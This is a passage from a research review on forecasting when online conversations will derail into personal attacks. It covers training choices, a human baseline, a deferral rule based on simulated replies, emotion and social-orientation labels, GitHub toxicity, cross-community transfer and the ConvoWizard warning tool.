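The standard way of training these models also favours the latest comment. It makes one training example from each conversation, with every comment except the last as the input and the outcome as the label. As Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard point out, the model learns to predict whether the next comment will be an attack, but in use it has to predict whether any later comment will be one.

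The two tasks differ because a conversation one comment from its end is unlike one still in the middle. People are often already angry just before an attack, while those in a civil conversation have often calmed down just before it ends, even if they quarrelled earlier. Ana and Ben's exchange would appear in the training data as messages 1 to 5, ending with Ana's link to the archive record, and would be labelled "civil". The model would not be trained to forecast from message 4, when Ben is most irritated and the outcome is still open. Across thousands of conversations, it would learn that a heated latest comment usually means an attack, because the training data would include few that led to an apology.

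During testing, the model does have to forecast after message 4, and Tran and colleagues suspect that it overestimates the risk at such moments. As evidence, they cite the best thresholds from 30 training runs of their six best models, which averaged 0.65, with 28 above 0.5. A higher threshold would compensate for overestimates in heated moments. However, the any-alarm rule could also lead to high thresholds, because each extra comment in a civil conversation is another chance for a false alarm.

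Yuan and colleagues found that all the models they tested forecast better as the conversation neared its end. They attribute this to warning signs building up, but training on the last moment would have a similar effect.

One remedy is to train on unfinished conversations as well, which Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard tried with BERT. They made up to three examples from each conversation, ending one, two and three comments before the last. They gave each example the label of the whole conversation and weighted the longest three times as much as the others. On Wikipedia, the mean horizon rose from 2.60 to 2.85 comments, and accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. On Change My View, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.5%, while the horizon rose only from 3.90 to 4.06.

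Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard blame the quality of the Reddit data, since one badly labelled conversation now produces several bad examples. That is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Altarawneh and colleagues also trained their graph model on unfinished versions of the same conversations, and its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Another possible cause is that Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard chose the number of examples and their weights using Wikipedia alone.

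Still, neither team gained accuracy from training on unfinished conversations, possibly because of the labels. The opening of a conversation that later derails may be polite, and labelling it "derails" trains the model to find a warning that may not be there. Ana and Ben's exchange, cut off after message 4, would be a useful example of a quarrel that subsides, but it would carry the same label as an exchange that was friendly throughout. Better training would require labels for where each conversation was heading at each comment. Tran and colleagues consider such labels difficult or even impossible to obtain because the judgement is so subjective.

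## People and a model compared: when to raise the alarm

The estimates are hard to improve without labels for how tense a conversation is at each comment. Kim and colleagues instead changed the rule for acting on the estimates. They first had people play the forecasting task as a game to see when players would raise the alarm, then built a rule that imitates a habit they believed the players had.

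The usual threshold rule does not account for what a system might gain by waiting. If a model puts the risk at 0.70 in two conversations, a threshold of 0.6 sets off an alarm in both. In the first, a user has asked a sharp question that the other person may simply answer. Waiting for one more comment does little harm there and will probably show whether an alarm is needed. In the second, two users have been calling each other liars for several comments, and the next comment may be the attack.

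Kim and colleagues argue that the threshold rule treats the conversation's future as fixed. That is a little unfair, because an accurate estimate of 0.70 already allows for a 30% chance that the conversation stays civil. Waiting can still help, since the next comment provides new evidence. These models' training also probably makes them overestimate the risk in heated moments, which would be a second reason to wait.

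### Nine volunteers and 84 conversations

The players were nine university students. Each saw Change My View conversations one comment at a time and could either reveal the next comment or guess that the conversation would go awry. Players got a conversation right if they raised the alarm before the attack appeared, or if they read a civil conversation to the end without raising it. They learned after each conversation whether they had been right, and they compared scores between rounds.

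After a warm-up, each participant played two scored rounds of ten conversations, half of which derailed. Both rounds used the same 84 conversations, assigned so that no participant saw one twice. Each round produced 90 verdicts, 45 on conversations that derailed and 45 on ones that stayed civil.

Kim and colleagues call this the first human baseline for the task. Zhang and colleagues tested volunteers in 2018, but those volunteers did not have to decide when to raise the alarm.

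| | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, round 1 | 62.2% | 48.9% | 24.4% |
| People, round 2 | 70.0% | 55.6% | 15.6% |
| Gemma2 9B, full test set | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |

On the 84 conversations that people saw, Gemma2, the leading model in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, had a false positive rate of 36.2%, more than twice the human rate in round 2. People's caution also led them to miss nearly half of the attacks, and their correct alarms came later than the model's.

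These percentages come from small counts. From round 1 to round 2, false alarms fell from 11 to 7 and correct alarms rose from 22 to 25. A change of that size could easily be chance, though Kim and colleagues interpret it as learning. The finding that people match the model's accuracy also depends on round 2. Over both rounds, people were right 66% of the time, with 52% recall and a 20% false positive rate.

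It is also unclear whether people were better forecasters or only more reluctant to raise an alarm. With its threshold raised to give a false positive rate of 16.6% on the full test set, the model had a recall of 49.8%. People's recall in round 2 was about six percentage points higher at a similar false positive rate, but six percent of 45 conversations is fewer than three. Most of the difference between people and the model could therefore come from their different thresholds for raising an alarm.

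### What happened after each alarm

Kim and colleagues reject that explanation. If people simply demanded more evidence, they would raise alarms at higher tension than the model does. With the model's own estimate of the risk as a stand-in for tension, people raised alarms at an average of 0.61 and the model at 0.72.

They then looked at what the tension did next. Writing Pₖ for the estimate after comment k, the drop in tension is

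Dₖ = Pₖ − Pₖ₊₁

and a positive value means that things calmed down. Tension fell after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of people's. (The count leaves out alarms where the next comment was the attack or the end of the conversation.) Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back selectively, at moments when they expect the tension to pass.

Using the model's output as the measure of tension weakens both comparisons. The model can't raise an alarm below its threshold, so its average has to be high, whereas people can raise one at any level. Chance would also produce some of the falls after the model's alarms. If the estimates fluctuate slightly at random, the first one above the threshold, where the model raises its alarm, will often be a random high, and the next will tend to be lower. People never saw the estimates, so they had no tendency to raise alarms at random highs.

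A fairer comparison uses only the moments when the model raised a false alarm. Tension fell after 71.6% of these moments overall, and after 78.6% of those where a person had chosen to read on. The seven-point difference is in the direction Kim and colleagues expected, but it is weak evidence that people foresee recoveries, because it is small and the sample has only roughly 15 false alarms per run of the model.

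### Simulating the next reply

The rule that Kim and colleagues built, which they call selective deferral, does not depend on whether they are right about people. It adds a check before each alarm:

1. The forecasting model estimates the risk from the conversation so far. If the estimate is not above the threshold T, there is no alarm.
2. If it is above T, a second language model writes ten possible next replies. This is Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers trained further on Change My View conversations.
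3. The forecasting model estimates the risk again after each simulated reply. A reply counts as calm if the new estimate is no longer above T.
4. If more than seven replies are calm, the system waits for the real next comment and starts again. Otherwise it raises the alarm.

In symbols, the system raises an alarm after comment k if

Pₖ > T and M − Σgᵢ ≤ τ

M is the number of simulated replies, here 10. The term gᵢ is 1 if the estimate after simulated reply i is above T and 0 otherwise, so M − Σgᵢ counts the calm replies. The alarm goes off if there are at most τ calm replies, here 7.

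In one of the paper's examples, users discussed whether anyone has ever tried to police Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life. The second user argued that calling something creepy amounts to calling it unacceptable. A third replied, "So what is your opinion?" and asked whether people should be forbidden to call DiCaprio creepy. The estimate rose from 0.59 to 0.65, above the threshold, so the model on its own would have raised a false alarm. The system waited because nine of the ten simulated replies were calm. The real reply brought the estimate down to 0.50, the third user explained that the question was sincere, and the conversation stayed civil.

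In the invented dispute between Ana and Ben, the estimate after message 4 is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.6. Suppose that in six of ten simulated replies Ana insults Ben back and the estimate stays above 0.6, while in the other four she does not retaliate. Four calm replies are too few for the system to wait, so it raises the alarm at once. This is still a false alarm, because the real exchange ends in an apology. The rule prevents a false alarm only when most of the simulated replies are peaceful.

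Waiting can also be a mistake. In another of the paper's examples, a user mocked the idea of an unknowable God with an expletive and a comparison to a film villain. Another user objected that this contributed nothing, and the estimate reached 0.65. Nine of ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The first user rewrote the argument in milder terms but ended with "There, that better?" The estimate fell to 0.47, then rose to 0.53 when the other user said no. The next comment was an attack, which moderators removed. The simulation had correctly predicted a calmer reply, but none of the ten simulated replies contained the sarcasm, and the estimate did not cross the threshold again before the attack.

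The rule can only hold back alarms. After the second comment about DiCaprio, all ten simulated replies pushed the estimate above the threshold, but there was no alarm because the current estimate was still below it, at 0.59. Kim and colleagues suggest that a future version could raise alarms earlier in such cases, though in this conversation that would have caused a false alarm.

### How much the rule adds

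The researchers tested the rule on the full Change My View test set and compared it with simpler changes to the same model. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B alone | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% | 69.1% |
| With selective deferral | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% | 72.1% |
| With random deferral | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% | 70.0% |
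| With a stricter fixed threshold | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% | 71.5% |
| Risk averaged over simulated replies | 70.2% | 76.6% | 36.2% | 68.1% |

Among 1,000 civil and 1,000 derailing conversations, the rule would prevent 76 false alarms but miss 77 more attacks, so accuracy stays about the same. The rule is an improvement if false alarms do more harm than missed attacks, which may well be true of a tool that interrupts people who are merely arguing.

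Random deferral tests whether the simulated replies carry any information. It holds back alarms about as often as selective deferral but chooses them by chance. Random deferral lowered recall by 7.1 points and false alarms by only 4.1, while selective deferral lowered recall by 7.7 points and false alarms by 7.6. The simulations evidently help to identify the alarms worth delaying.

The stricter threshold is a harder baseline to beat because it needs no simulation. The researchers used the test data to find the threshold that matched the deferral rule's false positive rate, which nobody could do in real use. At that threshold, the false positive rate was 26.7% and recall was 66.8%, compared with 68.4% recall for the deferral rule. Raising the threshold therefore achieves almost all of the reduction in false alarms, and the deferral rule adds 1.6 points of recall, or 16 more attacks caught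 in every 1,000.

That contribution is small but probably real. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for every value of τ from 1 to 9, and the deferral rule was more accurate each time, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. However, the nine results are not independent because they come from the same conversations, and accuracy varies by nearly a point between training runs of the same system.

A moderator can also use the setting τ to choose how readily the system raises the alarm. At τ = 9, where it waits only if all ten replies are calm, the false positive rate is 31.5% and recall is 73.9%. At τ = 1, they fall to 16.8% and 51.3%, close to the human figures, and accuracy drops to 67.2%.

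The same simulated replies did not help improve the estimate itself. Averaging the risk over the ten replies, a baseline adapted from *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, raised the false positive rate to 36.2%. Averaging probably did worse because it can trigger an alarm while the current estimate is still below the threshold, as it would have done after the second comment about DiCaprio.

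### Where waiting helps less

On the Wikipedia conversations, the rule reduced the false positive rate only from 36.7% to 35.3%, and recall fell from 75.4% to 71.6%. A stricter threshold did better on both, at 33.5% and 72.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the filtering of the Wikipedia data, which removes most quarrels that cool down and so leaves the rule few false alarms to prevent. This plausible explanation implies that the rule's benefit depends on how often tense conversations recover where the system is used.

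The simulation is also limited to one reply, so it could not show that the conversation about God would get worse after calming down for one comment. Looking further ahead takes more computation, because ten replies to each of ten replies makes a hundred versions. Longer simulations would also depend more on the simulator behaving like the real users, and its replies may be too polite. In one Wikipedia example, an editor deletes a colleague's section on Kepler's third law and hopes the colleague won't find this confrontational. In most of the simulated replies, the colleague assures the editor that there are no hard feelings, and in several he thanks the editor profusely. The real colleague conceded one point and disputed the rest, but remained civil.

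The system predicts the next step fairly well by its own measure. Estimated tension fell after 83.5% of the alarms it held back, compared with 55.3% of the model's alarms in general. But the same model's estimates determine both when to wait and whether waiting counts as right, so anything the model fails to detect, such as sarcasm, affects both.

Kim and colleagues also compared the wording of the real replies that followed the alarms, a check that relies less on the estimates. Phrases such as "people like you" and "why don't you" were more common after alarms that the system let stand, while users more often wrote "would argue that" or discussed how to "use the word" after alarms it held back. These phrases resemble the cues that Zhang and colleagues found in Wikipedia openings. The evidence is limited because the lists also contain phrases like "right to life" and "in the west", which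 reflect the topic more than anyone's manner.

None of the inputs is an affect score, so the experiment does not show whether a drop or rise in valence would help to decide when to wait. It does suggest testing affect scores for that decision, since a record of how quickly these two users calmed down earlier in the conversation might add information about the next reply that a simulator lacks. Kim and colleagues think similar rules could work in support conversations, and two of them have also studied pivotal moments in crisis counselling.

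When few conversations derail, most alarms are still false even with better timing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations derail and the rates from the test set hold. Gemma2 alone would raise about 364 alarms, of which 38 would be correct. With selective deferral it would raise about 288, of which 34 would be correct, so precision would rise from 10% to 12%. People performing as they did in round 2 would raise about 176 alarms, and roughly five out of six would be false.

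## Emotion labels and other signals: what improves a forecast and carries over to new communities

The only explicit measure of emotion in the forecasters described so far is the small sentiment list in *Conversations Gone Awry*. Several teams have since added such a measure, or labels for related qualities such as warmth or the purpose of a comment, and compared forecasts with and without these additions.

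Nearly all of these labels, like affective trajectories, come from text the forecaster already has. They can still help, because the labelling program may encode patterns in language that the forecaster would otherwise have to learn from its own training data. Labels should help most when the forecaster is simple or has few training examples. They might also help when the forecaster is applied to a community with an unfamiliar vocabulary.

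In his fourth message in the invented bridge dispute, Ben writes that he is tired of cleaning up after people who cannot follow a simple rule. The table shows what five kinds of description might record for that message.

| Description | Possible entry for Ben's message |
|---|---|
| Sentiment words | "tired" (negative), "simple" (mildly positive) |
| Emotion label | Anger |
| Social orientation | Cold |
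| Speech acts | Complaining, criticising |
| Summary of dynamics | Ben stops explaining the deletion and belittles Ana |

### Sentiment words and emotion labels

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2020), in *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations*, added sentiment to the 2018 regression model for pairs of Wikipedia conversation openings. Their program looks up each word of a message in three sentiment lists and records the strength of the three most positive and three most negative words. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.5%, and the model with sentiment did better in all ten runs. But the runs reshuffled the same 635 pairs, so their agreement is weak evidence that sentiment would help with new conversations. The 60.5% accuracy is also no better than politeness strategies alone achieved in 2018.

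On their own, scores for the strongest individual words gave 55.7% accuracy, while a feature recording whether each message was positive or negative overall gave 50.8%, about the same as guessing. This is discouraging for affective trajectories, which usually consist of one overall score per message, but the word lists may be at fault. The forecast for one derailing conversation was correct partly by luck, because the program had mis-scored two of the second editor's words. It scored "pretty" in "pretty useless" as the strongest positive word and counted "problem" in "no problem" as strongly negative.

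The same researchers then tried live chat from a video game, where messages average about four words. Each of the 26,964 conversations ended with a message that a player had reported, and the model used the ten messages before that one to predict whether a moderator would act. Moderators acted in 54% of cases, so always predicting action would be 54% accurate.

| Model | Messages used | Without sentiment | With sentiment |
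|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 10 | 50.9% | 57.4% |
| Recurrent network | 10 | 60.6% | 61.7% |
| Regression | 3 | 51.7% | 57.7% |
| Recurrent network | 3 | 60.9% | 61.8% |

Sentiment helped the simple model far more than the recurrent network, which can take the order of messages into account. Both models received only sentiment scores and the politeness and prompt features from 2018, not the words of the messages. The experiment therefore shows that sentiment improves a forecast made from those features, which is easier than improving one made from the text.

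Dropping the seven oldest messages made almost no difference. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury conclude that conversations turn bad quickly and that forecasts more than about three messages ahead are unreliable. That may be true of this chat, where a dozen players can talk at once and many of the older messages probably belong to other exchanges, but the result is weaker evidence about disputes between two people.

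The clearest test of emotion categories such as anger and sadness comes from a related task, predicting the emotion of the next message. In the York University thesis *Classification in Textual Conversations*, Altarawneh (2025) used an extended version of the graph model described earlier for this task. Adding human-made emotion labels for the earlier messages raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.607 to 0.645 on the IEMOCAP dialogue collection and from 0.390 to 0.399 on another, MELD. Emotions tend to persist from one message to the next, so the current label is a good guess at the next one, but it may be much less useful for predicting a personal attack.

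The thesis also covers derailment, but without emotion labels, which the Wikipedia and Reddit collections lack. The closest substitute is what Altarawneh calls common-sense knowledge, which consists of automatic inferences about what a speaker intended and how both people are likely to react. One such inference is that someone who is tired of arguing will irritate the other person. Adding these inferences to the text raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.2% on Wikipedia (about seven test conversations) and from 62.9% to 63.7% on Change My View (about eleven). When the Reddit model also had anonymous user identities, the gain was larger, from 63.2% to 65.9%. Some of this gain could come from emotion, since the inferences include emotional reactions, but they also cover intentions and effects.

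### Labels for how people treat each other

Two editors can both sound emotionally neutral while each insists on the last word. Morrill, Deng and colleagues (2024) tried to capture such situations in *Social Orientation* with a psychological theory that places behaviour on two scales, power and benevolence. Benevolence overlaps with valence, while power measures how far someone tries to lead or control the exchange. Combinations of the two give eight labels, including "Warm-Agreeable", "Assured-Dominant" and "Cold".

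GPT-4 labelled all 30,021 comments in the Wikipedia collection for about $1,000. The researchers then trained a small model, the tagger, to imitate it cheaply. The tagger was often wrong. For example, one editor wrote, "I can clearly see why you started an RfA with an attitude like that", referring to a request to become an administrator, and added a winking face. The tagger labelled this "Gregarious-Extraverted", probably because of the wink, but "Arrogant-Calculating" would have fitted better.

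Even so, the tagger's labels helped when training data were scarce. The table compares a small language model given the text, the same model with labels added, and a regression model given only the count of each label.

| Training conversations | Text | Text and labels | Label counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, about 250 | 55.3% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Wikipedia, about 2,500 | 64.5% | 65.3% | 65.5% |
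| Reddit, about 410 | 57.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Reddit, about 4,100 | 64.8% | 65.0% | 62.7% |

With 250 training conversations, forecasts from eight label counts beat those from a language model with 66 million parameters by almost seven points. The comparison slightly favors the labels, because the tagger that produced them had learned from GPT-4's labels on many more Wikipedia conversations. With ten times the training data, the language model nearly matched the label counts on Wikipedia and did better than them on Reddit.

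Using GPT-4's labels instead of the tagger's raised the full Wikipedia result to 68.3%. This figure should be read with caution because GPT-4 labelled whole conversations, apparently including the attack at the end. Its labels for the earlier comments may therefore reflect how the conversation turned out, which a live system could not know.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, tested similar labels in the system that votes on simulated continuations. GPT-4o gave each comment one label each for power, benevolence, arousal and political leaning. In one example, it labelled a comment telling another user that he was out of his depth in physics "assertive, confrontational, energetic, neutral". It labelled the reply, which began "Fair enough" and continued with sarcasm about speech recognition, "confident, dismissive, calm,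 neutral".

The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B to write the continuations, five for each test conversation, and another to classify them, with or without the labels.

| Information used by the Mistral classifier | Wikipedia | Reddit (Before Name Calling) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation so far | 64.5% | 90.4% |
| With labels | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| With continuations | 71.4% | 93.1% |
| With continuations and labels | 68.6% | 93.8% |

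The labels reduced the benefit of the continuations on Wikipedia and added 0.7 points on Reddit, about two conversations in a test set of roughly 260. The high Reddit scores come from a much easier task than the Change My View benchmark. Each example has three comments, followed by either a personal attack or a comment that changed the original poster's mind, so the model never has to recognise an ordinary unresolved argument.

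Label noise alone doesn't convincingly explain the poor Wikipedia result. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan suspect it because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time. But Morrill and colleagues' annotators agreed with GPT-4 on only 20% to 30% of comments, and their tagger matched GPT-4 on 35%, yet counts of the tagger's labels still predicted derailment. Many of the errors confused similar labels, such as "Cold" and "Arrogant-Calculating", which point to much the same outcome. Another possible reason for the Wikipedia result is that the model also had to generate labels for the simulated comments, which gave it more chances to make mistakes.

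The continuations helped mainly when Mistral had every comment before the final one, adding 6.9 points. They added only 0.6 points when it had the first four comments, and lowered the score by 1.5 points when it had the first two. In Altarawneh's thesis, adding a single generated reply to the graph model lowered its F1 score on both datasets, whichever of four language models wrote the reply. Generating several continuations and taking a vote is probably safer than relying on one, especially since Zhang, McKeown and Muresan also trained their classifier on simulated comments.

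### Summaries of conversation dynamics

A few sentences can describe a change that labels on individual comments would miss. *How Did We Get Here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) introduced summaries of conversation dynamics, which describe how people treated each other and leave out most of what they argued. For one debate about capitalism, an ordinary summary lists the participants' positions, while the human-written summary of its dynamics describes how one user rudely dismissed another's answer, the other responded with sarcasm and then apologised, and the two continued calmly.

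Summarizing 50 conversations by hand took roughly 140 hours, so the researchers also prompted GPT-3.5 to write summaries. Its summary of the capitalism debate describes the conversation as becoming heated and staying "argumentative, but civil", but leaves out the apology. Such omissions were common. In a comparison of 20 human-written and 20 generated summaries, 75% of the human-written ones included a change in tone, compared with 50% of the generated ones.

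To test whether the summaries help with forecasting, Hua and colleagues took long Change My View conversations and removed the last three comments and any attack. GPT-3.5 then predicted the outcome of 100 conversations. It was right 60.0% of the time from the transcripts, 58.3% from ordinary summaries and 67.3% from its own summaries of the dynamics. Two smaller models that the researchers trained for the task improved more, from about 50% on transcripts to 63.0% and 61.5% on the summaries.

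The test set is small, so the seven-point gain for GPT-3.5 amounts to seven conversations. It is also unclear whether tone produced the gain, because the summaries also cover rhetorical strategies and patterns of reply. The transcripts averaged 940 words and the human-written summaries 71, so some of the benefit may come from removing irrelevant text that lowered a weak model's accuracy.

The summaries made people faster but hardly more accurate. In a separate test with 20 students, those who read transcripts took 132 seconds per guess and were right 60% of the time. With human-written summaries, the time fell to 31 seconds and accuracy was 62%. The summaries also raised average confidence from 3.5 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, which could be a problem for moderators who act on such judgements.

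### Frustration on GitHub

Programmers use GitHub to share software and discuss its faults. Their discussions contain code and error messages, and words such as "kill" and "dead" often have harmless technical meanings, so GitHub is a hard test for methods developed on conversations from Wikipedia and Reddit.

Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Ahead*, collected 159 GitHub threads that became toxic and 207 that did not. Most of the toxic threads came from discussions that maintainers had locked, usually for being too heated. For comparison, the researchers used threads opened in the same projects shortly before or after. Annotators then looked in the toxic threads for earlier comments that turned the discussion from productive to negative.

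The first turning point typically came at the fourth comment and the first toxic comment at the eighth, with a median gap of three comments. In 64% of the threads the gap was under a day, but in a quarter it was over a week. A maintainer would therefore often have time to step in.

Bitter frustration marked 43% of the comments at turning points and 25% of the toxic comments. Impatience ("Issue not fixed in 30 days? Must be gone!") fell from 23% to 9% between the two stages, while insults rose from 6% to 25%. Failing tools and error messages set off 23% of the derailments, and technical disagreements set off another 20%.

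Comments at turning points also contained more negations, questions and second-person pronouns than ordinary comments. "You" or "your" appeared in 60.7% of them, compared with 43.9% of ordinary comments. This difference is similar to the one in Wikipedia openings. It may partly reflect length, because a longer comment is more likely to contain any given kind of word.

Imran and colleagues adapted the summaries of dynamics to GitHub. They prompt a language model to leave out technical content, identify what each person wants and which rhetorical tactics they use, track how the tone shifts, find what triggered the tension, and then write a summary. They use a second prompt to get a probability of toxicity based on the summary alone. In one summary, a user proposes a new version number and interprets the others' reluctance as a lack of planning. Another participant sarcastically demands an apology,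 and the first user threatens to stop contributing.

Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, gave the best result, with an F1 score of 0.901 at an alarm threshold of 0.3. The original prompt by Hua and colleagues scored 0.747 at the same threshold, and CRAFT's best score was 0.580. Qwen flagged 137 of the 159 toxic threads (86% recall) and 8 of the 207 others (a 4% false positive rate).

These rates look far better than anything on Wikipedia or Reddit, but the task was easier. The researchers excluded 34 threads that turned toxic without warning. The non-toxic threads were mostly routine discussions, so Qwen had to separate heated threads from ordinary ones, whereas a model on Change My View has to predict which arguments will end badly. Qwen also made only one forecast per thread, just before the first toxic comment. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's training data may include some of these public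 threads.

CRAFT is a poor baseline here. Raising an alarm on every thread would give an F1 score of 0.61, slightly better than CRAFT's, which suggests that the model transferred badly to GitHub. Comparing against Qwen's forecasts from the full transcripts would be more useful, but the study does not include them. The value of the new prompt is also uncertain. With Llama 3.3 70B and the best threshold for each prompt, the new prompt scored 0.852 and the one from Hua and colleagues scored 0.850.

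Imran and colleagues also removed one step of the prompt at a time. Leaving out the instruction to track the tone lowered the F1 score from 0.901 to 0.831, the largest drop of the four they tested. Without it, Qwen missed about 14 more toxic threads and raised about 6 more false alarms. Removing the search for triggers lowered the score to 0.842. The effects of removing the other two steps could be due to chance.

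This is the most direct evidence in these studies that attention to changing emotion improves a forecast, but it relies on a fixed threshold. With the full prompt, Qwen's score falls to 0.614 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.644 at 0.5, so much of the drop from removing a step could come from a slight shift in the probabilities. Retuning the threshold for each version would show how much information the step adds.

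### Moving a forecaster to another community

The GitHub prompt needs no training data, but its threshold needs adjusting. On a separate set of 308 GitHub threads, 65 of them toxic, Llama's best threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.5. Qwen's F1 score fell to 0.797 on the same set, with a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 7%. At those rates, if one thread in 50 turned toxic, about one in five of Qwen's alarms would be correct.

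Social-orientation labels also transferred reasonably well. A tagger trained only on Wikipedia labelled the Reddit comments, and a forecaster trained on the label counts from about 410 Reddit conversations reached 62.0% accuracy, five percentage points more than with the text. The transfer was only partial, because the forecaster still learned from Reddit outcomes.

Yuan and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the forecaster has no examples from the new community. They used speech acts, which are things people do with a sentence, such as complaining, apologising or questioning. A large open language model labelled each sentence in the training data with acts from a list of 50, judging by how a listener would take it. For example, it labelled "Yeah, you're right, you should definitely be able to redefine terms" as disagreeing and criticising, because the writer was being sarcastic.

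The forecaster learns to predict these labels and derailment at the same time. After training, it works from text alone, which avoids the delay of labelling every new comment. Yuan and colleagues built one version that combines the text with speech acts and another that forecasts mainly from the acts it detects.

The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage, averaged over several training set sizes. This area is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. Guessing would score 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit and 23 on GitHub, where toxic threads are a minority.

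| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Text and speech acts | Mainly speech acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Reddit | 61.1 | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Reddit | Wikipedia | 65.9 | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Wikipedia | GitHub | 41.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit | GitHub | 42.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |
| GitHub | Wikipedia | 59.1 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| GitHub | Reddit | 56.3 | 57.6 | 56.0 |

Speech acts add little when a model is trained on Wikipedia and tested on Reddit, or the reverse. They help much more when the model is tested on GitHub, whose vocabulary differs most from the other two. There the version that relies mainly on speech acts does best, probably because it depends less on words learned from the training community. When trained and tested on the same community, that version usually did worse than plain text.

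The advantage depends heavily on how the researchers score the forecasts. The table uses their averaging method. Under the usual rule that any alarm is final, the speech-act version's gain shrinks from 15 points to 5 for transfer from Wikipedia to GitHub, and from 10 points to less than 1 for transfer from Reddit to GitHub. The GitHub test set is also small, with around 180 threads, about 40 of which derail.

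The threshold itself transfers poorly between communities. When the researchers trained on GitHub and tested on Reddit with the threshold tuned on GitHub, every model's average F1 score across the two outcomes was worse than guessing. The models could still rank the conversations somewhat better than chance. A new community would therefore need some labelled conversations of its own to set the threshold, even if it reused the rest of the system.

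Descriptions of what people are doing to each other thus carry over better than vocabulary does. Many of these descriptions involve emotion, since complaining implies displeasure and coldness implies a lack of warmth. The evidence that emotion carries over on its own is weaker. Strong negative words were warning signs both on Wikipedia and in the gaming chat, but Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury trained a new model for the chat. Their results show that the same kind of sign is useful in both places, but not that a model trained on one would work on the other.

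### Emotion that the model already infers

Emotion labels may fail to improve a forecast because emotion is irrelevant to the outcome, or because the model already infers it from the words. Results with different amounts of training data favour the second explanation. Counts of social-orientation labels reach 62% with 250 conversations, but they would predict no better than chance if warmth and hostility were irrelevant. The text model starts far behind and catches up as its training data grow, which is consistent with it gradually learning the same distinctions. Speech acts show a similar pattern, since the combined model's lead over plain text disappears with the full Reddit training data, even when the models are tested on GitHub.

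An experiment by Morrill and colleagues supports this reading. In the Reddit model that used both text and labels, they replaced the labels with random ones and left the text unchanged. This changed a fifth of its forecasts (275 of 1,368), so the model was relying on the labels. Yet the correct labels had raised its accuracy by only 0.2 points over text alone. The most likely reason is that the labels mostly repeated what the model could have learned from the text.

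Neither result isolates the effect of emotion, because the labels also record dominance and intention. A more direct test would be to rewrite the comments in a flat tone while keeping every claim and question, then measure how much accuracy the text model loses.

The evidence that changes in emotion matter is even weaker. Label counts ignore order, so the 65.5% they achieve on Wikipedia doesn't depend on whether a conversation was warming up or cooling down. The tone step in the GitHub prompt covers both the tone and how it changes, so removing the step can't show which of them matters. Shuffling the labels while keeping the text in order would separate the effect of change from that of overall tone. If accuracy stayed the same, the trajectory would add nothing beyond the overall level of warmth or hostility.

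## ConvoWizard and Wikipedia moderators: how people use a forecast

Two studies looked at how people use CRAFT's forecasts, which benchmarks don't measure. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) gave a warning tool called ConvoWizard to people writing replies on Change My View. In *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022) showed Wikipedia administrators a list of live discussions ranked by risk. Both tools show how the estimated risk changes, so the studies give some idea of whether people find a trajectory useful, though neither tool measures emotion.

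### What ConvoWizard users see

ConvoWizard is an extension for the Chrome browser. When a user clicks "reply" on Change My View, it adds two boxes to the page.

The first box rates the discussion so far. If CRAFT's risk estimate is above 0.55, it shows a warning that the discussion is tense, on a red background that deepens as the risk rises. Otherwise, it shows a neutral message.

The second box rates the draft. Every five seconds, the extension sends the unfinished reply to a server, where CRAFT treats it as the next comment and estimates the risk again. The box turns red if the draft raises the risk, and green if it lowers the risk in a discussion that was already tense.

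Suppose Ana and Ben had used the tool in their dispute about the bridge. When Ben answers message 3, the estimate is 0.50 and the first box is neutral. His line about people who cannot follow a simple rule raises the estimate to 0.70, so the second box turns red. If he posts it anyway, Ana sees a red warning when she clicks "reply". When she adds the link to the archive record, the estimate falls to 0.35 and her second box turns green.

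Because the model's forecasts are sometimes wrong, the researchers worded the tool's messages as information about "tension", without advising users whether to post or assigning blame.

### What users reported

The researchers recruited people through a pinned announcement on the forum and direct messages to active members. They excluded accounts with no history there, partly to keep out trolls who might use the tool to write more provocative replies. In the first phase, the tool was active in every discussion for 30 days. The 47 people who finished this phase and completed a survey each received a $20 gift card. Fourteen of them also finished a second, 60-day phase.

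Of the 35 people who remembered the draft box changing, 27 found it at least somewhat useful and 25 said it had affected their wording. Nineteen believed it had stopped them from posting something they might have regretted. Chang and colleagues report this as 54%, which counts only those 35 people. It is 40% of all 47 participants.

The tool made some people more aware of tension. One participant, who did not always read the earlier comments, went back to them after a warning. Another rarely thought about tension and treated the tool as a reminder to choose different words. But 22 of the 47 participants thought they could judge the tension in a discussion better than the tool could, while only 15 thought they could do so for their own drafts.

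In the survey, 62% of respondents (29 of 47) said that the tool had at least sometimes warned them about a harmless draft, while 34% said it had at least sometimes missed a draft that would raise tension. Most of the 29 answered "sometimes", and nine answered "often" or "very often".

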